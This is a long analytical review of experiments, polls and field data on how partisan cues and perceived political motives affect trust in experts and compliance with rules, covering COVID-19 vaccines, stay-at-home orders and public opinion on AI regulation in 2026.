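Even a prestigious scientific source can lose its reputation for neutrality. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) studied the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

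News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, so these are large drops.) Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most. Zhang then offered everyone a choice of sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 37% of Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

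For AI, the loss of readers matters most, because people who stop consulting an agency they think has taken sides won't see its test results, however good they are. Still, *Nature* had openly backed a candidate, which a regulator would rarely do. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. An AI testing body could perhaps recommend a strict rule without much damage to its reputation, as long as it stayed out of elections.

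### Endorsements and vaccinations

Research on COVID-19 vaccines comes closer to measuring compliance, because it covers what people intended to do or did. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including Donald Trump in a video of a speech. Others saw endorsements from Democrats or a neutral message. Unvaccinated people who saw the Republican endorsement reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 7.0% higher than in the Democratic group and 5.7% higher than in the neutral group. Most of the gap between the two endorsements came from the Republican one raising intentions. But Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing to encourage other people to get vaccinated.

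In an experiment a few months earlier, in October 2020, an endorsement from Trump cut Americans' intentions to get vaccinated by about 9 percentage points and pushed the parties further apart, according to *Endorsements vs. information*. No vaccine was available yet, and about two-thirds of the comparison group said they intended to get one. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a medical expert who advised the White House, raised intentions by 5.5 points without dividing people by party. Showing people both endorsements cancelled the harm from Trump's.

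These results are compatible because the earlier experiment included Democrats and the later one did not. An endorsement can persuade a leader's own supporters and repel a larger number of other people. The date may also have mattered, since Trump was weeks from an election in October 2020 and some people may have suspected that a vaccine would be released early to help his campaign. That suspicion would be a form of perceived partisanship, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of a general dislike of Trump.

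*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared a video of Trump with a video of a public health expert among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the comparison group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because the 85% is an increase in the ratio of yes to no answers. If 20 people had said yes for every 80 who said no, the video would have raised the 20 to 37.

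*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these vaccine studies that counted actual injections. In October 2021 the researchers spent almost $100,000 on a 27-second YouTube advertisement made from Fox News interviews in which Trump recommended the vaccine. The advertisement reached about 6 million people in counties picked at random from areas where vaccination was lagging. They estimated that it produced 103 extra first doses in the average treated county. Over 1,014 counties this comes to about 104,000 doses, or roughly one per dollar spent.

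The estimate is very uncertain. If the advertisement had no effect, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 50 fewer vaccinations per county to 260 more. When Larsen and colleagues measured vaccination as a share of the population and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer marginally significant. They compared counties that got the advertisement with counties that did not, so the study can't show that Trump was a better messenger than a doctor would have been. The effect seemed stronger in counties where Trump's support was less overwhelming, which is a little surprising if the advertisement worked through loyalty to Trump.

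In these vaccine studies, the party cue came from an endorser, and the vaccine itself stayed the same. Regulators also have to decide who will run a programme. In 2017 the political scientists Amy Lerman, Meredith Sadin and Samuel Trachtman published a field experiment on health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, which President Obama signed in 2010. Republicans had been less likely than Democrats to enrol through the government's insurance exchanges. The gap closed when the researchers played down the government's role and sent people to a private website. Some AI developers might likewise accept a safety test more readily from a private auditor than from a federal agency. But insurance benefits the buyer, while much of a safety test's benefit goes to people other than the developer.

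### Experiments on AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, chose between pairs of imaginary AI rules. The rules covered workplaces, policing and warfare. They varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature adds to a rule's appeal.

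Respondents chose rules that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that favoured innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. People on the left and right had similar preferences. Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

These results suggest that people have no deep ideological objection to AI safety rules that a party cue could activate. They do not show how people would respond to such a cue, because the hypothetical rules were not linked to any party, president or target company. An American who likes the idea of government oversight may feel very differently about oversight by the Trump administration or by a Democratic one.

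*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) varied perceived partisanship, though of a chatbot. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held views on economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works well or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger warning added a picture of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House.

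Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and after the milder one by 0.93. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34% to 22%. Both partisan warnings weakened the conversation's effect more than a message that the chatbot had some bias in no particular direction, so people were reacting to the partisanship and not just to the suggestion that the chatbot was unreliable. The warnings affected Democrats and Republicans about equally.

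If officials' test results lost persuasive power in the same proportion, a suspicion of partisanship would weaken their case considerably but leave most of it intact. The two situations differ, though, because the chatbot could answer objections over several rounds, which an agency that classifies its evidence cannot do. The chatbot also had no power over anyone, and people might treat a biased argument more leniently than a biased order.

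Neither AI experiment isolates the effect of the motive behind a rule. The welfare and COVID-19 experiments don't either, because a party label changes several beliefs at once. Someone who hears that Democrats back a policy may revise their guesses about what it contains, how long it will last and why Democrats want it. A direct test would keep the administration, the company, the order and the evidence the same, and vary only the officials' reasons. All participants could read an internal memo that justified the order with test results, with a line added for half of them about the chief executive's attacks on the president. Any difference between the two groups' willingness to obey would be the effect of motive.

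### Loyalty or information

Party cues can influence people by giving them information as well as by appealing to their loyalty, as the Bayesian account predicts. A liberal who reads that nearly all Democrats oppose a job training programme might reasonably infer that the newspaper left out something bad about it, which could explain why Cohen's students imagined menial work.

Zhang's results support this interpretation. Trump supporters who had been sure that *Nature* would not endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who had fully expected an endorsement. This difference makes sense if people were responding to new information, because a mere reminder of party politics should have reduced trust about equally in both groups. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes an experiment by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in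 which clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. One would expect this if people rely on cues because they lack information rather than because they are lazy.

Other findings are harder to explain this way. Some of Cohen's students agreed that the evidence for the job programme was strong but opposed the programme anyway. People whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about the chatbot wrote longer and more argumentative replies, which looks more like defending their side than discounting a doubtful source. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, the effect of the endorsement depended on how much people thought Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, which could reflect either loyalty or trust in those politicians' judgement.

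A regulator can address a lack of information, for example by letting outsiders repeat its tests, but it has much less influence over party loyalty. For AI, how much each matters probably depends on how much evidence officials release, because people who can't see the tests have little besides the party label to judge by.

### How long the effects last

Almost all of these studies measured people's reactions within minutes. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reactions can be short-lived. In the study, 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap between participants' feelings towards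 the two parties by about 11%. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all of the differences between the groups had disappeared.

Zhang's study leaves open whether the damage to *Nature* lasted. But people hear a real party cue many times, from leaders, news programmes and friends, and a single message in an experiment may understate the effect of this repetition. Some evidence suggests that opinions also move when the policy is real. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, used two Finnish welfare reforms as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures from the parties they preferred. An experiment can also understate the effect of a party cue if everyone already knows which party backs a rule, because telling half of the participants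 again will have little effect, even if the knowledge has already changed their behaviour.

### Survey answers and compliance

Attitudes also tend to move more than behaviour does. Zhang measured both in the same people on the same scale. Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by 0.85 standard deviations, but their requests for its article fell by only 0.29. Voelkel and colleagues tested climate messages, some of which changed attitudes, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Larsen and colleagues' central estimate is that Trump's advertisement produced fewer than two extra vaccinations per 100 people it reached, although many of those people had presumably already been vaccinated or had skipped the advertisement.

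Requesting an article and getting a free vaccine are also easier than most of what an AI rule would require. Nobody in these experiments had to give up a product they depended on or delay a launch worth millions of dollars. Participants faced no penalty for refusing either, so the results apply best to rules that are hard to enforce, such as a ban on downloading an open-weight model at home.

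## Surveys on AI: shared concern, divided trust

In the experiments above, researchers told people which side backed a rule, whereas opinion polls record what people already think. How partisan AI safety looks in these polls depends on the question. Most Republicans and most Democrats want more rules for AI, and many in both parties worry about AI. The parties disagree much more about whom they trust to make and enforce those rules.

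### Concern about AI

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the gap has closed. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the shares were 50% and 51%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

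Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart since. In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll, described by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a smaller gap in early October, when 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. Neither question matches Pew's, so these figures don't prove that concern became more partisan. The question about AI's pace is also partly about President Trump, who wants companies to build it quickly, yet more than half of Republicans still said it was developing too fast.

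People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to give up for safety. In a September Politico poll, summarised by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the United States should slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead over China.

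### Support for rules

Pollsters have asked about AI regulation in many ways in 2026, and majorities of both parties have supported it almost every time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May poll for Fox News, and *AI Toplines* (AIPI, 2026) reports a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In early October, Navigator Research asked whether people wanted more regulation, and Reuters and Ipsos asked whether they wanted stricter regulation, as International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported.

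| Date (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| May | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| June | Companies should have to submit advanced models for government review before release | 70% | 62% |
| October | The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% |
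| October | There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

AIPI's wording sometimes favours regulation. One item asked people whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. It gave no opposing argument, and 84% agreed. AIPI's estimates of total support are therefore probably too high. But slanted wording should push both parties in the same direction, so AIPI's comparisons between the parties are more useful.

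Some of those comparisons suggest that Republicans are more likely to support a policy when their own side is running it. When AIPI described model testing as something the federal government was already doing with AI companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it. When the question said that White House officials were considering a formal safety review, support was almost equal, at 66% and 64%. But when a question compared safety review to the approval of new drugs and attributed the idea only to "other officials", Democrats were more supportive, by 76% to 64%. The poll included only about 350 people from each party, so a nine-point gap could be due to chance, and the questions differed in other ways too.

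The gap between the parties also widens as the proposed rule gets stricter. In AIPI's poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose guardrails over no regulation. When the alternative to no regulation was a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 73% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The parties disagree about international coordination as well. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

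### Trust in the enforcer

In March 2025, Anderson and Bishop report, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Most Democrats distrusted China, but they trusted the EU more than their own country. This could be because Trump had just taken office, or because the EU had passed a broad AI law and the United States had not.

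The Annenberg survey allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered questions about rules and about leaders. The parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. The centre presents this as a sign of low polarisation because the gap was the smallest of the eight issues it tested. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points. 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same on AI, roughly twice as many as said so about the economy. But 65 points is still a very large gap, and it mostly reflects Americans' loyalty to their party's leaders across issues.

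Republicans are less likely to approve of Trump's AI policy than of his overall performance. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 4% approved of his AI policy. The parties were much closer on priorities, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans putting safety ahead of innovation.

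Polls differ on which party the public prefers on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), Democrats led by 32% to 23%, and 44% trusted neither party or didn't know, compared with 20% on immigration. The New York Times/Siena result may look more partisan than the others because its question made it harder to answer "neither".

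Many of the people who distrust politicians also distrust the industry. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and industry. A third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% chose AI companies. The support for independent experts agrees with the seven-country COVID-19 experiment, in which plans from nonpartisan experts divided people less than plans from politicians. But Navigator asked about hypothetical experts who had no names, employers or past donations and had not been appointed by a politician.

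### Whether trust follows the party in power

The simplest explanation for Pew's figures is that people trust regulators when their own party controls them. Testing this would require answers to the same question under both a Democratic and a Republican president. Anderson and Bishop give trust figures only for March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, so it is unclear whether Democrats trusted regulators more than Republicans did under President Biden.

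Pew's question about concern covers both presidencies, and the answers only partly fit the theory. Republican concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, as it should have if Republicans felt safer with Trump in charge. Democratic concern rose by five points over the same period, but it had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier cause of the earlier increase than anything the parties did.

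Companies' reputations fit the theory better. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later, Axios reported. The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. During those two years, Trump returned to the White House and several technology executives became close to him. Democrats may have concluded that these companies had sided with Republicans, or they may have become more worried about their jobs. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

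Anthropic is an exception, with a score that differed by only one point between the parties, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people simply rated companies by their relations with the president, Republicans should have scored Anthropic lower and Democrats should have scored it higher. Most people may not have heard of the dispute. In October, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Navigator Research. Republicans' growing fondness for AI companies may also have offset their annoyance with this one. Without a 2024 score for Anthropic, it is impossible to tell from the one-point gap whether the dispute changed anything.

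### Anthropic and Trump's autumn

Several pollsters asked about that dispute directly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, commissioned a February 25 survey of 1,976 adults, reported in its *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Of those surveyed, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach, and 29% called it necessary for national security.

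The party gap in ITIF's survey grew from eight points to 28 as the questions came closer to government force. Among Democrats, 73% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees, compared with 65% of Republicans. Fewer said AI companies should be allowed to rule out uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans). The gap was widest on using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, which 57% of Democrats opposed but only 29% of Republicans did. Republicans usually say they are the party more suspicious of government power over business, so partisanship probably explains some of this, although many of them may also defer to the military.

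That deference had limits. In a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, 52% of Republicans said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Officials in the dispute wanted Anthropic to remove limits on its models, whereas a safety restriction would add them. People who supported the company then might, for the same reason, support a government order to restrict a dangerous model.

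There is less survey evidence about the June order itself. AIPI finished its interviews on June 11, just before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models. The company had restored access by the start of July, as Fortune (2026) reported. The main published findings from the autumn polls are about Trump's handling of AI in general and don't show whether the public saw the order as a safety measure or as revenge.

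The autumn provided a rough test of whether Republicans take their opinions on AI rules from Trump. In September, Trump attacked AI "doomers" and wrote that the technology needed only a "strong and smart" president as a guardrail, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. On September 29, he announced the voluntary accord with AI companies. In both October polls, taken a few days later, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules. Few would have if they had been following his earlier remarks closely. No poll asked the same question by party just before those remarks, so support may have slipped somewhat, but it clearly didn't collapse.

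Republicans' feelings about AI itself did change. In September, 47% were favourable and 48% unfavourable. By early October, Navigator Research found that 54% were favourable and 39% unfavourable. This may have been a response to Trump's enthusiasm or a recovery from a month of alarming news, since Republicans had been about as favourable in December 2025 as they were in October. They could like AI more and still want the government to regulate it. Even among Americans who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

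Trump's softer tone did not noticeably improve his ratings. His approval on AI was 31% in AP-NORC's September poll, 33% in Navigator's October poll and 26% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November. These pollsters used different samples and questions, so the drop in November may not be real.

The most common complaint in these polls is that Trump has done too little. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all. A third of Republicans agreed, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). A voter who thinks officials are careless doesn't necessarily think they are serving their party. Pollsters have mostly asked about approval and competence, not motive, so there is little data on whether voters think officials' motives are partisan.

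### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Voters' views on AI rules are still not very firm, so how politicians present the rules matters a lot. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines early AI bills in state legislatures. It includes a survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, which 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans.

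The parties differed more over who should regulate. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less willing than Democrats to expand the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Formal regulation was the first choice of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and most other Republicans preferred lighter oversight. A legislature could therefore pass a safety rule with votes from both parties and then fail to fund the staff to enforce it.

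The survey included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans and could easily have missed a real gap of 15 points, so the large differences it found are more reliable than the apparent agreements. Legislators who answer an academic's email about AI may also be more interested in the subject than their colleagues are.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four triggers that can turn an AI bill into a partisan dispute: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which groups take sides, and which existing policy area the bill becomes attached to.

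A 2019 Idaho bill dealt with software that courts use to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then argued that nobody could see how it weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Lobbying by bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, also helped the bill.

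Illinois shows how changing the type of rule affected bipartisan support for regulating AI in hiring. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

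Colorado passed one AI law on party lines in 2021 and a stricter one with some Republican votes in 2022. The 2021 law concerned discrimination in insurance pricing. The debate set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. The 2022 law restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, and six academics supported it. The industry was poorly organised, and the inclusion of schools kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

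The four bills differed in too many ways to show which trigger mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that became law, and partisanship may have been strongest where bills failed. None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk. Still, the pattern fits later events. In 2026 the Justice Department attacked Colorado's newer AI law, which deals with discrimination, a subject on which the parties already had fixed positions. A model that can break into a power grid is a newer problem, and neither party is identified with it yet. Federal licensing of such models is less promising, because it revives an old argument about the size of government.

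Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was superficial. Republicans may have accepted mild rules to head off tougher ones, while Democrats accepted them as a first step. AIPI's results are consistent with this, since the party gap was five points for guardrails and 17 for a ban. When a poll finds that 61% of Republicans favour stricter regulation, many of them may still oppose an actual strict bill.

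### Opinion and compliance

None of these surveys measures compliance. Most respondents were ordinary adults or voters, who will never have to test a frontier model or report an incident to a regulator, and the legislators surveyed write rules for other people to follow. Compliance could depend more on what AI companies' chief executives think of the Commerce Department than on what voters think, and national polls don't record those executives' opinions.

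Trusting a regulator to be effective is also different from feeling a duty to obey it. A Democrat might expect the Trump administration to regulate AI badly but still think companies should follow its orders because it won an election. A Republican might trust the same officials completely but keep using a restricted model because it is convenient. Behaviour can also differ from stated attitudes. About 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI still report using it, according to Navigator Research.

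A more useful survey would question people affected by a restriction. During the two weeks in June when Anthropic's models were restricted, a pollster could have asked the models' users whether they thought the order was political, and whether they had waited, switched to another model or looked for a way around it. The pollster could then have checked their accounts of what they did against usage records.

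## What people did under rules from the other party

For pandemic rules, researchers have phone data on how long people stayed at home and state records of who died. For income tax, they have the income people reported on their returns. These records don't include people's opinions of the officials in charge, so most researchers have used party as a substitute, comparing people living under their own party's leaders with people living under the other party's.

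### Staying at home in spring 2020

Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other public places between January and July 2020. They compared counties by Trump's share of the vote in 2016. Democratic areas had more Covid-19 cases and issued stay-at-home orders earlier, so they compared counties in the same state during the same week and adjusted for population density, cases, deaths, income, occupations and weather.

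After these adjustments, in the week of April 6, when Americans were going out least, a county where Trump had won 81% of the vote still had 11.5% more visits than one where he had won 41%. By the week of May 11 the difference was 15.2%. These percentages make the gap look bigger than it was, because visits had fallen so much overall. For every 100 visits in late January there were only about 36 in the week of April 6, so a gap of 11.5% was about four visits. People had given up the other 64, so the partisan gap equaled only 6.5% of the total decline that week, and 15% in mid-May.

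Much of the gap probably came from different beliefs about the virus. In April 2020 Allcott and colleagues surveyed 2,000 adults. Strong Democrats estimated a 60.5% chance of catching COVID-19 within a month without any distancing, and strong Republicans estimated 49.6%. Respondents also predicted the number of new cases that month, and half could win money for accuracy. The money did not narrow the gap between the parties' predictions, so people apparently believed their predictions. Someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to stay home, whatever the governor's party. Suspicion of officials could have caused that belief, but so could different news sources. The gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for the news people followed.

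Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility*, found that people in more Republican places moved around more as anti-COVID rules became stricter, but less as deaths rose. Doubts about the virus can't easily explain this, because people who simply thought it was harmless should not have reacted to the deaths. The pattern looks more like resistance to the rules themselves, though governments often tightened rules as deaths were rising, which makes the two reactions hard to separate.

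The gap also did not close as people learned more about the disease. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses and found that the gap lasted until at least February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying.

For most of that time, however, Republicans had their own president in office, and he often played down the danger. A Republican who kept going out may have been following a leader rather than defying an opponent. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro also dismissed the severity of the pandemic. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities that gave him more of their votes. His supporters can hardly have thought that their own president was using the virus against them, although they may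 have thought so of state governors.

### Why advice from Republican governors is informative

American governors allow a better comparison, because many Republicans and many Democrats lived under governors from the other party. Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors’ recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, found the date in March 2020 when each governor first advised residents on Twitter to stay at home. Using phone data from 3,100 counties, they found that the typical time spent at home rose by an average of about 10 minutes a day after this advice, compared with counties whose governors had not yet given it.

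Democrats who follow a Democratic governor's advice may be showing loyalty, or they may have been worried about the virus already. These explanations make different predictions when the advice comes from a Republican governor. If people follow their own side, Republicans should respond more than Democrats. But if unlikely messengers are more persuasive, Democrats might respond strongly, because these governors were breaking with a Republican president.

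| Extra minutes at home per day after the advice | Republican governor | Democratic governor |
|---|---|---|
| County that Trump lost by 10 points | 24 | 9 |
| County that Trump won by 29.5 points | 9 | 13 |

Democratic-leaning counties responded far more strongly to Republican governors than to Democratic ones, as the theory of unlikely messengers would predict. Loyalty to the governor explains the results poorly. In states with Republican governors, residents of the typical Republican county, which Trump had won by 45 points, stayed home for less than four extra minutes. They may have been listening to the president instead.

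In March 2020, Grossman and colleagues found, Democratic and Republican counties under Democratic governors did not differ significantly in how much people stayed home. This is evidence against the view that people ignore rules from the other party. If Republicans suspected those governors of exaggerating the danger for political reasons, they stayed home anyway.

Timing is the main weakness of this comparison. The typical Democratic governor gave the advice six or seven days before issuing a formal order, and the typical Republican governor one day before. By then the outbreak was worse and people were more frightened, so the same advice may have had more effect. Grossman and colleagues adjusted for cases, deaths and state orders, and checked that local orders did not explain the result, but they could not adjust for how long worried Democrats had been waiting for a Republican governor to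 say something.

Formal orders also seem to have reduced the partisan gap. After advice alone, people in Democratic-leaning counties stayed home for about 21 extra minutes and people in Republican-leaning counties for about 10. An order then added between nine and ten minutes in Republican-leaning counties but fewer than five in Democratic-leaning ones. By these estimates, the gap fell from about 11 minutes to about six. The estimated effect of orders in Democratic-leaning counties is very imprecise, so the true reduction could be much larger or smaller.

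### Evidence closer to suspected motive

By contrast, Cornelson and Miloucheva (2022), in *Political polarization and cooperation during a pandemic*, found that in states where the last election for governor had been close, people took fewer precautions when the governor came from the opposite party. The difference was greatest where the state had acted forcefully against the virus. In an earlier version, *Political polarization, social fragmentation, and cooperation during a pandemic* (2020), they also found that the difference was greater in states where the opposing party's supporters were more hostile.

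These results fit perceived partisanship quite well, because a forceful order from a hostile party is the most likely to look like an attack. But the evidence is weaker than Grossman and colleagues' phone records. According to Sharkey (2020), the researchers surveyed about 1,000 people in 12 states through an online marketplace for small jobs. People reported their own behaviour, and the survey covered only 12 governors, who differed in much more than party. One unusually persuasive or careless governor could noticeably change the result.

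*Toeing the Party Line*, by Douglas and Sutton, asked about political interests directly. Across three surveys of about 400 Americans each, both parties' supporters agreed that the Democratic Party wanted people to take the virus seriously, so Democrats saw caution as good for their side and Republicans saw it as good for their opponents. These perceived interests statistically accounted for part of the link between party and people's responses to the virus. This comes close to measuring perceived partisanship itself. But a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that people who already disliked masks and lockdowns came to believe, as a result, that such measures helped the Democrats.

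### Vaccines and deaths

Vaccination also differed by party before COVID-19. During the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, Americans who shared the president's party were 4 to 10 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated than supporters of the other party, depending on the vaccine. Differences in trust in government appeared to explain the gap. The gap reversed when the presidency changed parties, so a lasting difference in the parties' attitudes to medicine can't explain it.

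COVID-19 vaccines became widely available just after Biden replaced Trump. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) studied deaths before and after this in Florida and Ohio, where they could match individual deaths with voter records from 2017. Their data covered 538,159 people aged 25 or over who died between 2018 and 2021. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, age group and county would normally have died, and counted deaths above that number as excess deaths.

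Until the end of March 2021, Republicans and Democrats had almost the same excess death rates. Adjusted for age and state, the Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From April, when all adults in the two states could get vaccinated, the Republican rate was 7.7 points higher. For every 100 deaths normally expected in each group, about 126 Republicans and 118 Democrats died. The gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates. Wallace and colleagues estimated a gap of 10.4 points in an earlier version, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, so the size of the gap depends on the data and the method.

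The timing makes vaccination a likely explanation. Differences in age, income and rural residence between Republicans and Democrats didn't change suddenly in April 2021, and they should have mattered in the first year as well. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know who had been vaccinated. Other risks, such as untreated illness or a lack of health insurance, could have become more important when the Delta variant arrived. Almost all of the gap came from Ohio, and in the 65–74 age group Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Both results are hard to explain if Republicans everywhere were refusing the vaccine for the same reason.

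*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* reports death rates up to three times as high in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask mandates between October 2020 and February 2021. Wallace and colleagues found no gap between individual Republicans and Democrats in that period. Both results can be true, since loose rules expose everyone in a county to infection, including its Democrats. Some of the later gap may also be part of a longer trend. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, although its link with mortality became consistently significant only after 2020.

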